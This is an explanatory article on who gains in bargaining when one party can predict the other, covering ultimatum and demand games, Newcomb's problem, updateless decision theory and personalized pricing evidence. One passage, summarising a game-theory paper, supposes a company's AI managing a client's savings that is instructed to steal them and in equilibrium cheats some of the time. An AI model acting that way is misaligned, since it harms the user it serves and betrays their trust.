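# Who gains in bargaining when one side can predict the other

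## What does it mean to predict the other side in a bargain?

In bargaining, parties who could all gain from an agreement settle how to share the gain. A buyer and a seller bargain over a price, and a union and an employer bargain over wages. Each party usually has to guess at the other's limits, and much of what people call bargaining skill is guessing well while staying hard to read. Sometimes only one party, the predictor, can forecast the limits or choices of the other, the predicted side. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have studied who comes out ahead in that case, and two of their main results favor opposite sides.

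### Ten dollars to divide

Suppose a sponsor will give Ana and Ben $10 if they agree on how to split it, and nothing if they don't. The surplus is the total gain from a deal over no deal, here the full $10. A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal, here zero for both. Now suppose a neighbour has promised Ben $3 if the talks fail. His outside option rises to $3 and the surplus falls to $7, because $3 of the $10 would only replace money he could have had anyway.

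A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away. For someone who cares only about money, it equals the outside option or is a cent above it. But Ben may refuse $1 out of pride even though refusing leaves him with nothing, in which case his reservation value is above his outside option.

If two people splitting $10 would each settle for $1, every split from 9–1 to 1–9 leaves both better off than no deal. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) observed that the parties can know this range and still not know where in it to settle. At any split in the range, at least one of them would have accepted less, and the other knows it. Something else has to determine the split, such as a rule about who makes the offer, or a tactic.

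Schelling was interested in the tactic of commitment, in which one side gives up its freedom to act otherwise later and does so in a way the other side can recognise. For example, Ben might sign an enforceable bet under which he forfeits $10 if he accepts less than $8. He would then be worse off taking $7 than walking away, and Ana has to take that into account if she sees the contract in time. If she never sees it, Ben has given up his flexibility without gaining anything.

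A party's best response is the action that leaves it best off, given what the other side does. If Ben has irrevocably claimed $8, Ana's best response is to take $2. When one party fixes its action first and the other learns it and best-responds, game theorists call the first the leader and the second the follower.

Which player is the leader and which is the follower depends on who knows the other's move, not on who acts first. Suppose Ana can predict Ben's move perfectly and bases her own on that prediction. Even if she acts on Monday and he acts on Tuesday, she is the follower, because she responds to his move and he doesn't respond to hers. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, proved a version of this for games in which one player can simulate the other, for instance by running its source code. If someone subsidises the simulation,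 the player who can simulate always does, and the simulated player becomes the leader. They assumed that a simulator always best-responds to what it learns, so it never rejects a poor share in protest.

### Two sets of rules

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) introduced the ultimatum game, in which a proposer makes the only offer on how to split $10. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. According to *Ultimatum Game*, a page in EconPort's online economics handbook, the textbook prediction for players who care only about their own money is that the proposer keeps everything, or all but the smallest possible amount.

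In a classroom experiment by David Dickinson that EconPort summarises, responders refused many positive offers and usually accepted only splits close to equal, even though refusing left them with nothing. A proposer who had predicted only this outside option of zero would have offered too little and lost the deal. The proposer needs to predict the responder's reservation value, which is the least the responder will accept.

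In the demand game, two players divide $10 by each naming a share at the same time. If the demands total $10 or less, each player receives what it demanded; otherwise both get nothing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a version by Vladimir Slepnev in which demands are whole numbers from 0 to 10. Demands of 4 and 3 pay $4 and $3 and leave $3 unclaimed, while two demands of 6 pay nothing. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly $10, such as 5 and 5 or 9 and 1, is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each demand is a best response to the other. A player who can predict the other's demand can always keep the total from exceeding $10, but to do so it must settle for what the other leaves.

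### A limit and a policy

The word "predict" covers two different abilities, and a good deal of confusion about who gains comes from running them together.

Ana may know a limit that Ben had before the bargaining began. Given his needs and his sense of fairness, he would take $2 but refuse $1, and nothing he does while bargaining will change that. If Ana learns his limit, she can use it. A shop is looking for this kind of limit when it uses purchase records to work out the most a customer would pay.

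AI systems can already make rough forecasts of this sort. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) told a language model to play as a person with given levels of traits such as fairness and risk aversion. They searched for the levels that best reproduced a real person's choices in several economic games, then used that profile to predict the person's choice in a game they had left out. The ten roles they studied include the responder in the ultimatum game, where they predicted the smallest offer the person would accept. Averaged over all the roles, and using the number of traits that worked best for each game, the profiles' error was 1.11 times that of a statistical model trained directly on other people's play in the missing game. Using a randomly drawn person's choice as the guess gave an error 1.43 times the statistical model's, so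 the profiles reduced the error of random guessing by a little over a fifth. The study used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, and data largely from classrooms, often with no money at stake.

Ana may instead know Ben's policy, a rule for what a party will do in each situation it may face. "Accept $4 or more, refuse anything less" is a policy for a responder. If Ben knows that Ana will read his policy before she makes her offer, and he can still choose one, he will take her reading into account, and a higher minimum may get him a better offer. The two cases can look identical from outside, because in both Ana predicts that Ben will refuse anything below a certain amount. They differ in whether Ben could have chosen that amount because of her prediction.

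Adopting such a policy is harder than announcing it. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes this as a general difficulty with threats and promises, since often their only value is in influencing the other side's choice, and once the other side has chosen, there is no reason to carry them out. If Ben says he would refuse $2 but would actually take it, a good predictor will foresee that he would take it, and she will have found his limit after all.

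When the proposer in an ultimatum game can predict the responder, each side can lead in one respect. Ana leads with her offer, which Ben sees before he answers. If Ben had a real choice of policy for answering offers, he leads with that policy, since Ana predicts it before she makes her offer.

### The two opposed results

In one result that favours the predictor, a party makes the only offer and knows the least the other side will accept. It can offer exactly that much and keep the rest. If the two are dividing $10 and the other side would accept $1, the predictor keeps $9.

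The other, which goes back to Schelling, favours the predicted side. A party that has visibly committed itself, or that plainly cannot hear the other's demands, leaves its opponent to choose between giving way and getting nothing. A better-informed opponent sees this more clearly and gives way more reliably. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a human playing the demand game writes 9, trusting a powerful predictor to foresee this and write 1.

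Both can be true, since they rest on different assumptions about who manages to fix what before the other acts.

### Two meanings of "gain"

"Ana gains from predicting Ben" may mean that she ends up with more than Ben. It may also mean that she ends up with more than she would have without the prediction, and either can easily be true without the other.

Suppose Ana and Ben play the demand game over $10. Without forecasting, they split the money evenly half the time, and the other half their demands clash and they get nothing, so each averages $2.50. Now suppose Ana learns to forecast Ben's demand. Ben knows she can, so he demands $7, and she takes the remaining $3. She gets fifty cents more than before, but less than half of what Ben gets.

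The reverse can happen in the ultimatum game. Suppose that without a forecast, Ana would have offered $2 and Ben would have accepted. Once Ben knows that she can predict his policy, he decides to refuse anything under $4. Ana then offers $4 and keeps $6. That is still more than Ben gets, but her ability to predict him has cost her $2.

Kovařík and colleagues describe a case in which the predictor does better than it would without prediction, but gains less than the party it predicts. Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let a company's AI manage it for a profit of $50,000, split evenly, but the company might have instructed the AI to steal the money. Without simulation, she most likely walks away and neither side earns anything. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first, there is a better equilibrium in which she sometimes simulates it and sometimes trusts it without checking, while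 the company cheats 7 percent of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. In other games, they find that simulation helps only the simulator, helps only the simulated player, or harms both.

A person deciding alone cannot lose by having a piece of information, because they can always ignore it. *Studies in the Theory of Quantum Games* repeats the standard warning that being better informed can leave a player worse off in a game, because others who know about the advantage adjust to it. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) includes a related theorem that a leader never does worse by leading than it would if both sides moved at once, provided the follower has a single best response to each action. The follower may do better or worse than under simultaneous moves. An accurate predictor is often a follower, so the leader's guarantee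 does not cover it.

### Newcomb's problem and updateless decision theory

Philosophers have argued about a simplified version of the predicted side's position since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already examined the chooser, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the chooser would take that box alone. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so mostly find the million. The argument for taking both is that the money is already either there or not, and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus. The puzzle arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than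 chance. If it is right with probability R whichever way the chooser goes, people who take one box do better on average when R × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which is true of any R above 0.5005.

People bargaining with a superhuman AI, one far better than them at tasks including predicting human behaviour, would be in a position like that of the chooser in Newcomb's problem. The AI could study them before making an offer, in the extreme case by running a detailed model of their brains, as the predictor does in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). It would set its terms based on its prediction, and the people would then decide whether to accept. Refusing a $1 offer would resemble leaving behind the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Refusing cannot change the offer already made, but the AI may make a better offer to someone it expects to refuse a low one. The parallel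 is imperfect because Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed payout rule and has no stake in the outcome, while a bargainer wants the surplus. People responding to an offer also know what it is, whereas Newcomb's chooser cannot see into the opaque box.

Many people behave like one-boxers when they hear that an AI has predicted them. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran Newcomb's problem with $1 in one box and either $3 or nothing in the other. In their first study, 41 of 100 participants left the sure dollar when told that an "AI system" had forecast their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had set the contents. The AI in these experiments made no real forecasts, so leaving the dollar gained participants nothing. The result is about how readily people take themselves to be predictable, and it doesn't show whether leaving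 the dollar would pay against a predictor that works.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gives a systematic reason for leaving the dollar. A UDT agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before it observed anything, even when its observations alone favour a different action. It also treats its decision as the output of a procedure, so a predictor who simulates that procedure accurately must get the same output. Soares and Fallenstein thought the idea promising but knew of no fully satisfactory way to formalise it.

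Suppose a UDT responder receives an offer of $1 from a proposer who predicts well and would rather give up $5 than lose the deal. The responder compares rules for answering any offer. Accepting anything would lead the proposer to offer $1, while refusing less than $5 would lead the proposer to offer $5, so the responder refuses the $1. A proposer who had predicted this correctly would have offered $5, but if the proposer predicted wrongly, both get nothing.

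## Why does a predictor who makes the offer take the whole surplus?

Suppose Ana can make one offer for splitting the $10, and she has correctly predicted that Ben's limit is $2. If she offered less, he would refuse and she would get nothing. He would accept $2, so offering more would only reduce her share. She therefore offers $2 and keeps $8. (At exactly $2, Ben doesn't mind whether he accepts or refuses, so Ana can add a cent if that worries her.) For any limit r below $10, she offers r and keeps 10 − r.

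If Ben's limit is $2 because a neighbour will pay him $2 if the talks fail, the surplus is $8 and Ana takes all of it. If his limit comes from pride, the deal leaves him $2 richer, but he considers himself no better off than if he had refused. In both cases, he gains nothing relative to his limit.

The extraction result assumes that Ben cannot commit to a rule he would later prefer to break. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) points out that every possible split of the money is a Nash equilibrium of the ultimatum game. If Ben's rule is to refuse anything under $5, Ana's best response is to offer $5, and since she does, he loses nothing by keeping it. Game theorists exclude equilibria like this one by requiring subgame perfection, which means that Ben's answer must be best for him at every offer he might face, including offers Ana never makes.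 If Ben cares only about money, he would accept $1 once Ana offered it, so his rule does not meet this requirement.

### What the forecast is worth

Now suppose Ben's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $5, and Ana cannot predict it. If she offers x dollars, where x is at most 5, he accepts with probability x/5, and she makes (10 − x) × x/5 dollars on average.

| Ana's offer | Chance Ben accepts | Ana keeps if he accepts | Ana's average |
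|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 40% | $8 | $3.20 |
| $3 | 60% | $7 | $4.20 |
| $4 | 80% | $6 | $4.80 |
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 100% | $4 | $4.00 |

Without a forecast, Ana does best by offering $5, which Ben always accepts. His limit, the least he would accept, averages $2.50, so he gains $2.50 on average. If Ana can predict his limit, she offers exactly that and keeps $7.50 on average, leaving Ben no gain. The forecast moves an average of $2.50 from Ben to Ana but creates no new wealth, because they would have reached a deal anyway.

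When the range of limits is wider, prediction also allows deals that would otherwise fail. Suppose Ben's limit could be anything up to $10. If Ana can't predict it, she still offers $5, but he now refuses half the time. She averages $2.50 and he averages $1.25. With a perfect forecast, she averages $5, because she gains his $1.25 and another $1.25 from the deals that would have failed.

A fairly coarse forecast can give Ana most of the gain from a perfect one. If limits again range from $0 to $5 and she learns only which one-dollar band the limit falls in, such as $2 to $3, her best offer is the top of that band, and she keeps $7 on average. That is $2 more than she would keep without a forecast, while a perfect forecast would add $2.50.

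Economists study this situation as one-sided private information, where one party knows both sides' reservation values and the other knows only its own. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) cites Samuelson's *Bargaining under asymmetric information* (1984) for the prediction that the informed party can capture most of the surplus by making take-it-or-leave-it offers that push the other side towards its reservation value.

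But it matters what the informed party knows. Ana knows the least Ben would take, which has no bearing on what $2 is worth to him. When a seller knows the quality of the goods and the buyer doesn't, the buyer has reason to distrust any price the seller is happy with. *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (Samuelson and Bazerman, 1984) describes a company worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely, and always worth 50 percent more to a buyer. Only the owners know the value. If the buyer bids $60, the owners sell only when the shares are worth less than $60 to them, which is $30 on average. The buyer then pays $60 for shares worth $45 to him on average. Every other positive bid also loses money on average, so the buyer's best bid is zero, although both sides could gain from a sale in nearly every case.

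Letting the owners name the price wouldn't help, because owners of a worthless company would name the same price as owners of a good one. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) shows that in this example no voluntary procedure produces trade unless the company is worth at least twice as much to the buyer as to the owners.

In Samuelson and Bazerman's experiments, buyers mostly bid as if the owners knew no more than they did, and lost money on average. Informed sellers who could name a price didn't use their full advantage.

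### Removing the assumptions

The derivation needs Ana's offer to be final, Ben's limit to stay where it is, and nobody else to be competing for his agreement.

In *Posted Prices vs. Haggling*, Myatt and Rasmusen (2011) call the finality of the seller's offer a hidden assumption in standard discussions of perfect price discrimination, in which a monopolist charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay. If the buyer can haggle, the two have to split the surplus even when the seller knows the buyer's limit exactly. Myatt and Rasmusen work through the case of an even split.

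Suppose Ben can refuse Ana's offer and make one last counteroffer, but the delay shrinks the $10 to $9. Both would take anything over zero. In the second round Ben could keep practically the whole $9, so Ana has to offer him $9 at once and keeps $1. If the delay shrinks the money to $1 instead, she offers $1 and keeps $9. She predicts him perfectly in both cases, and her share depends on how much is left when he gets the last word. (People don't play this way. Güth and Kocher report that Güth and Tietz tried both rates of shrinkage, and the lopsided one-tenth share never came about.)

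Even when the rules allow only one offer, Ana may find it hard to stop at one. If Ben turns down $2, she would rather offer $3 than lose the deal, and if he expects that, he has a reason to turn down $2. Ausubel and colleagues similarly object that one-shot bargaining rules require the parties to give up gains they both know exist.

Ana's forecast would gain her nothing if Ben could raise the lowest offer he will accept to $5 because he expects her to predict it. She would keep $5, the same amount she made without a forecast.

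A rival can cost Ana even more. Say Carla also has $10 to split with Ben, he can deal with only one of them, and both know he would take $2. Ana offers $2, Carla offers $2.10, and they keep outbidding each other until Ben is offered nearly the whole $10. Knowing his limit helps neither of them. If Carla has only $6 to split, Ana wins with an offer just over $6 and keeps a little under $4.

*Auctions Versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) compares selling a company through a plain auction with no minimum price to selling it through the best possible negotiation with one bidder fewer. When the bidders' private estimates are independent, the auction always brings in more. The seller, like Ben, is the party others are competing for, and gains more from one extra bidder than from any amount of negotiating skill. Private information also matters less in large markets. Ausubel and colleagues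 cite a model with equal numbers of buyers and sellers in which the loss from hidden limits falls with the square of the number of traders on each side, so doubling that number cuts the loss to about a quarter.

### What people refuse

*Experimental and behavioral economics*, a set of lecture slides by Falk, reports the results of an ultimatum game experiment that Werner Güth and colleagues published in 1982. Twenty-one pairs divided 4 or 10 German marks. Seven proposers offered an equal split, and the average offer was 37 percent of the money. When experienced players played again a week later, the average fell to 32 percent and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

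Later experiments had similar results. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 percent on average and responders refused 16 percent of offers. Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 percent and almost never accept offers well below 20 percent. A few responders refuse offers of more than half. Given these refusals, proposers earn most by offering between 40 percent and an equal split, so a proposer who can't tell one responder from another should be generous even if she cares only about money. Ana's best offer without a forecast was $5 for the same reason.

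Limits vary with place and circumstances. Sánchez, Cuesta and Roca, in *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory*, cite average offers of 43 to 48 percent among university students, but 26 to 58 percent across 15 small-scale societies. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that when the sum is larger, proposers offer a smaller share and responders refuse less often, but *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019) reports almost no effect on offers (0.02 standard deviations). Refusals matter more to a predictor than offers do, and the finding by Oosterbeek and colleagues suggests that limits are a smaller fraction of larger sums.

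*The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* describes three experiments with more than 1,250 participants, none of which reproduced a well-known finding. Researchers had believed since the 1990s that proposers who earn their role, for instance by doing well on a quiz, offer less than proposers who get it by chance.

Averages are of limited help to Ana because she needs to know Ben's own limit. Güth and Kocher wrote in 2013 that researchers still couldn't predict an individual's behaviour in the game from observable characteristics. In 2026, Jackson, Manning and colleagues built trait profiles from people's choices in other games, and these predict somewhat better than guessing. A more direct method is to ask the person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building digital models of particular people, records how over 2,000 people said they would respond to each possible split of an imaginary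 $5. But asking may affect the answer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders were less willing to accept when they had to answer for every possible offer in advance. A predictor who relied on such answers would probably lose few deals, but she would pay more than she had to.

### Why people refuse

The most widely used explanation is that people dislike having less than the other player. In a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, a responder offered s out of $10 values the deal at s − α(10 − 2s), where α measures how much he minds each dollar he is behind. He refuses if this value is negative, so the lowest offer he accepts is 10α/(1 + 2α). If α is 0.5, for example, he refuses anything below $2.50. According to *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, researchers still don't agree on which values of α are plausible.

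Fehr and Schmidt's figures, fitted to earlier ultimatum experiments, allow a more realistic estimate of what prediction is worth. They gave 30 percent of people an α of 0, 30 percent 0.5, 30 percent 1 and 10 percent 4, so the limits are $0, $2.50, $3.33 and $4.44. Without a forecast, a proposer who cares only about her own money does best by offering $3.33. Nine in ten people accept, and she averages $6. If she can predict each person's limit, she averages about $7.80. The forecast therefore earns her about $1.80 more, a smaller gain than in the example with evenly spread limits.

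Others think people follow moral rules. A person might ask what would happen if everyone acted as he does. Someone who would refuse less than $4 but offer only $3 would get nothing if he bargained with a copy of himself. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) combines this reasoning with a dislike of getting less than the other side. In its model, people refuse some positive offers if and only if they have that dislike. For these people, moral reasoning raises the smallest offer they will accept.

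In the model fitted to experimental data, two quite different types of people had positive limits. When the other player has no say in the split, the first type gives nothing and the second gives a lot. A predictor who assumed that either generous or selfish people were easy targets would therefore misjudge some of them.

In both of these accounts, Ben's limit is a fact about him that Ana can discover and use, but in a third it is closer to a tactic. Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan (2023), in *Ultimatum game: regret or fairness?*, argue that responders refuse in order to force better offers, and that this makes sense only when the responder regrets losing the offer less than the proposer regrets not having made a better one. They use this to explain why responders in experiments refuse an 8–2 split more often when the proposer could have chosen 5–5 than when the only alternative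 was 2–8. Refusing might push a proposer towards an equal split, but it is unlikely to push one towards keeping only $2. The usual explanation is that responders judge intentions, and don't blame a proposer for declining to give away $8.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when the responder is richer than the proposer. On the regret account, a richer responder can better afford to lose the money and should refuse more often, while an explanation based on fairness or intentions suggests they should refuse less often. The weak point of the regret account is that most of these experiments are anonymous and happen once, so refusing cannot improve a later offer. The account therefore works only if people bring habits from ordinary life into the laboratory.

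Ben may change his limit once he knows that Ana is using it, unless it is a stable taste rather than a stance. The evidence doesn't settle which it is, and people probably differ. Cooper and Dutcher (2025), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled seven studies of repeated play with changing partners and found that responders' behaviour shifts with experience, which is evidence against a completely fixed taste.

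A limit could also be a preference that a player brings to each bargain, and still have evolved because players who had it earned more. Sánchez and colleagues simulated a population in which every player has a fixed limit and, as proposer, offers the least it would accept. Now and then a copy of the richest player, sometimes with a slightly different limit, replaces the poorest. Even when every player starts with the lowest possible limit, the average climbs to around 40 percent of the sum being divided. None of these players chooses its limit, so a predictor who met one could offer that limit and keep the rest.

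## How much do sellers gain by predicting what each buyer will pay?

A price tag is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a shop usually makes the same offer to everyone because it can't tell what each customer would pay. A seller that uses personalized pricing predicts what each buyer would pay and bases that buyer's price on the prediction. Personalized pricing is the largest real-world test of whether a predictor can take the whole surplus.

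Suppose a song download costs nothing to supply, and buyers' values for it (the most they would pay) are spread evenly from $0 to $1. The seller faces the same problem as Ana when Ben's limit could be anything up to $10, with every amount a tenth as large. The best single price is 50 cents, which half of the buyers pay. Per potential buyer, the seller then averages 25 cents, buyers gain 12.5 cents, and another 12.5 cents of possible gain is lost because the other half don't buy. A seller who can predict each buyer's value and charge exactly that doubles its average to 50 cents and leaves buyers with no gain.

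Most real sellers know something about each buyer but not everything. The next table gives the results in cents per potential buyer.

| What the seller knows | Prices | Seller's profit | Buyers' surplus | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall spread of values | 50¢ | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Whether a value is above or below 50¢ | 25¢, 50¢ | 31.3 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| Which 25-cent band a value is in | 12.5¢, 25¢, 50¢, 75¢ | 39.1 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
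| Every value exactly | Each buyer's value | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Buyers do best here when the seller knows a little about them. If the seller knows only which half a buyer is in, it charges the upper half 50 cents, as before, and the lower half 25 cents. Nobody pays more than before, and more people buy the song. With the finer bands, the seller charges 75 cents to the buyers who value the song most, and buyers as a group end up worse off than under a single price.

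### How sorting can help buyers

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out every split of the surplus that a monopolist's partial knowledge of its buyers can produce. In their model, the seller's knowledge sorts buyers into groups, and the seller charges each group the most profitable price. Any resulting split must meet three conditions. Buyers can't lose, because they can refuse to buy. The seller can't make less than it would with the best single price, because it could charge that price to every group. And the two sides together can't gain more than the good's total value to the buyers. Bergemann and colleagues proved that every split that meets these conditions results from some way of sorting the buyers.

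For the song, this means the seller makes between 25 and 50 cents, and buyers get between zero and whatever remains of the 50 cents. The best sorting for buyers gives them 25 cents, twice what they get under a single price, while the seller still makes 25 cents (Tekdir, 2026, *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*).

An earlier version of the paper, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), gives an example in which data about buyers could benefit only the buyers. Suppose there are 75 buyers, and the good is worth $1 to 15 of them, $2 to another 15, and so on up to $5. If the seller charges everyone the same price, it does best at $3. It sells to 45 people and makes $135, and the buyers gain $45 in total. Now suppose someone sorts the buyers into three groups and tells the seller which group each buyer is in.

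| Group | Buyers at $1 | At $2 | At $3 | At $4 | At $5 | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | $1 | $27 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | $2 | $72 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | $3 | $36 |

In group A, the seller could charge $3 instead, but it would sell to only nine people and make the same $27. In group B, a price of $3 would also bring in the same $72. If the seller picks the lower price when two prices make the same amount, everyone buys. The seller still makes $135, and the buyers' gain doubles to $90. Moving a few of the buyers willing to pay the most out of the cheaper groups would make the lower price more profitable there. Other ways of sorting the same people can leave buyers with no gain, even though the seller still makes only $135.

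The outcome depends on who sorts the buyers into groups. A seller in this model never loses by knowing more, so a seller that collects its own data will try to learn every buyer's exact value. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that holds the data and releases it to sellers in whatever form helps consumers most, perhaps because of pressure from regulators. Even then, buyers would have a reason to lie. Someone who values the good at $5 pays $1, $2 or $3 depending on her group, so she would like the company to think she values it at $1.

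A regulator also rarely knows how buyers' values are spread, a problem Tekdir studies. If the regulator knows only that values lie between $0 and $1, buyers could gain at most about 37 cents each on average, whatever the market and however buyers are sorted. Buyers reach that average in a market where the seller has no data about individuals, because their values are spread in a way that gives the seller no reason to prefer a high price.

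### Buyers who know less about their own values

A buyer can sometimes create such a spread by staying partly ignorant. Suppose she doesn't yet know what the song is worth to her, and any value from $0 to $1 is equally likely. If she learns its exact value before she sees the price, the seller charges 50 cents and she gains 12.5 cents on average, as above. If she learns nothing, she expects the song to be worth 50 cents, so the seller charges 50 cents and she gains nothing on average.

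But suppose the buyer learns only whether the song is worth more than 62 cents to her. If it isn't, her best estimate of its value is 31 cents, and if it is, her best estimate is 81 cents. At a price of 81 cents, she would buy only 38 percent of the time, and the seller would average a little under 31 cents. At 31 cents, she would always buy. The seller therefore charges 31 cents, and her gain averages 19 cents, about 50 percent more than if she knew her value exactly.

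In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, Roesler and Szentes (2017) found the best way for a buyer to learn what a good is worth to her. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, her estimates should fall between about 0.2 and 0.87, distributed so that every price in that range earns the seller the same average profit. The seller then charges about 0.2 and always makes a sale. The buyer gains about 0.3 on average, and the seller's profit falls from 0.25 to about 0.2. She sometimes pays more than the good turns out to be worth to her. Because she buys whatever she learns, learning helps her only by keeping the price down.

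A buyer's ignorance helps her only if the seller knows how much she has learned when setting the price. In *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021), the buyer can instead pay for information in private. As the cost of that information falls towards zero, the outcome approaches the worst one that could arise if information were free.

It also doesn't protect her from a seller who can predict her estimate. Such a seller would charge whatever she thinks the song is worth, whether 31 cents or 81, and on average she would gain nothing.

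### What a real seller gained

The best field evidence comes from two pricing experiments that Dubé and Misra ran in 2015 at the hiring website ZipRecruiter, described in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022). The customers were small businesses looking for staff, and the standard price was $99 a month. In the first experiment, 7,867 potential customers were each randomly assigned one of ten prices from $19 to $399. At $99, 24 percent subscribed, and at $399, 11 percent still did.

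Before seeing a price, each business had described itself and the job it was advertising. Dubé and Misra turned those answers into 133 variables, such as the state the job was in and whether it came with medical insurance, and used them to estimate how each business would respond to any price. They then compared the best single price with the best personalized prices.

| Pricing | Price | Expected revenue per potential customer |
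|---|---|---|
| Old price | $99 | $25.09 |
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 |
| Personalized | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 |
| Personalized, capped at $499 | $126 to $499 | $42.21 |

An extra customer cost the company almost nothing, so revenue was close to profit. Personalized prices would have raised profit by 19 percent over the best single price. That is well short of the doubling in the song example, but a large gain from asking a dozen questions.

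Customers' total surplus would have fallen by 25 percent, from about $95 to $71 per potential customer. They would have lost roughly $3 for every extra dollar the company made. Because the company had only rough information, it would have quoted some businesses more than they were willing to pay and lost sales that perfect prediction would have kept.

Nevertheless, 63 percent of businesses would have paid less under personalized pricing than under the single price of $327, and the median personalized price was $277. Those paying less tended to be smaller firms that offered fewer benefits to their staff, while the businesses willing to pay the most would have paid more. This comparison makes personalized pricing look somewhat better for customers, because the single price is more than three times the $99 that ZipRecruiter was charging. Even with personalized prices, every business in the sample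 would have paid more than $99.

The estimates of the biggest losses are also guesses, because about a quarter of the personalized prices were above $399, the highest price tested. The company's managers would not charge more than $499, partly because they feared losing goodwill. With that cap, the company would still have made 8 percent more than with the best single price, and customers' surplus would have fallen by only 2 percent.

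In the second experiment, new customers saw either $99, $249 or a personalized price of up to $499. Among the small businesses, revenue per potential customer came to $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59, respectively. Raising the single price from $99 to $249, which relied only on knowing customers as a group, therefore earned ZipRecruiter about $15 more per potential customer, and predicting what each customer would pay added less than $4. That smaller gain is somewhat uncertain, since Dubé and Misra put the probability that personalized prices beat $249 at 87 percent. The company raised its standard price to $249 and was still charging it years later.

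Other estimates vary widely. Dubé and Misra cite an earlier study by Shiller in which tailoring Netflix's prices to customers' demographics raised profit by only 0.8 percent. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarises a model of a ride-hailing platform that knows how much each rider minds paying and waiting. Personalized pricing raises the platform's profit by about 8 percent over uniform pricing, and drivers' profit by 13 percent. Riders' total surplus falls by 2 to 3 percent, although 62.5 percent of riders are better off. As at ZipRecruiter, a minority who would pay a lot lose more than the majority gain.

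### How common is it?

Outsiders find it hard to tell which companies do this. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 volunteers in four American cities put the same groceries from the same store into their Instacart baskets at the same time. Nearly three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, with differences of up to 23 percent, according to Tom's Guide's *Massive report discovers Instacart charges different prices at the same stores*. That December, Instacart ended the price-testing programme, which was meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

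Different prices for different shoppers don't show that the seller predicted what each would pay, because the prices may be random, as they were in ZipRecruiter's first experiment. But a seller needs random tests like that one before it can personalize prices well.

The evidence on ride-hailing also doesn't isolate the effect of prediction. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2025) analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK. After Uber brought in a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, while drivers' inflation-adjusted hourly income, before running costs, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber also took a larger cut of expensive trips. We would expect these changes if Uber had become better at predicting how much riders would pay and how little drivers would accept, but it could also have produced them by raising fares and commission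 for everyone.

*Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) shows what an analyst can infer about consumers' gains or losses by looking at a monopolist's prices and sales in two periods, without access to the seller's own data.

### When sellers compete

All the results so far assume a single seller, or one that doesn't expect rivals to react. ZipRecruiter's managers, for instance, expected no response from competitors. When several sellers can predict the same buyer, they may undercut each other until the prediction earns them nothing extra.

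In a simple example, two shops at opposite ends of a street sell the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. Residents are spread evenly along the street, and each wants one item. They dislike walking the whole street as much as paying $10, and walking half of it as much as paying $5. If each shop sets a single price for all residents, both end up charging $10, and each makes an average of $5 per resident of the street.

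Now suppose both shops know where everyone lives and can charge each resident a different price. Someone in the middle is equally close to both shops, so they undercut each other until she pays almost nothing. People living next door to one shop would have to walk the whole street to reach the other, so the nearer shop can still charge them $10. Everyone else pays less than before. Prices average $5, and each shop makes only $2.50 per resident.

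Each shop earns more by predicting, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither could predict than if both could. If only one can predict, and the other has to post a single price first, the predictor makes about $5.60 per resident and its rival makes $1.25.

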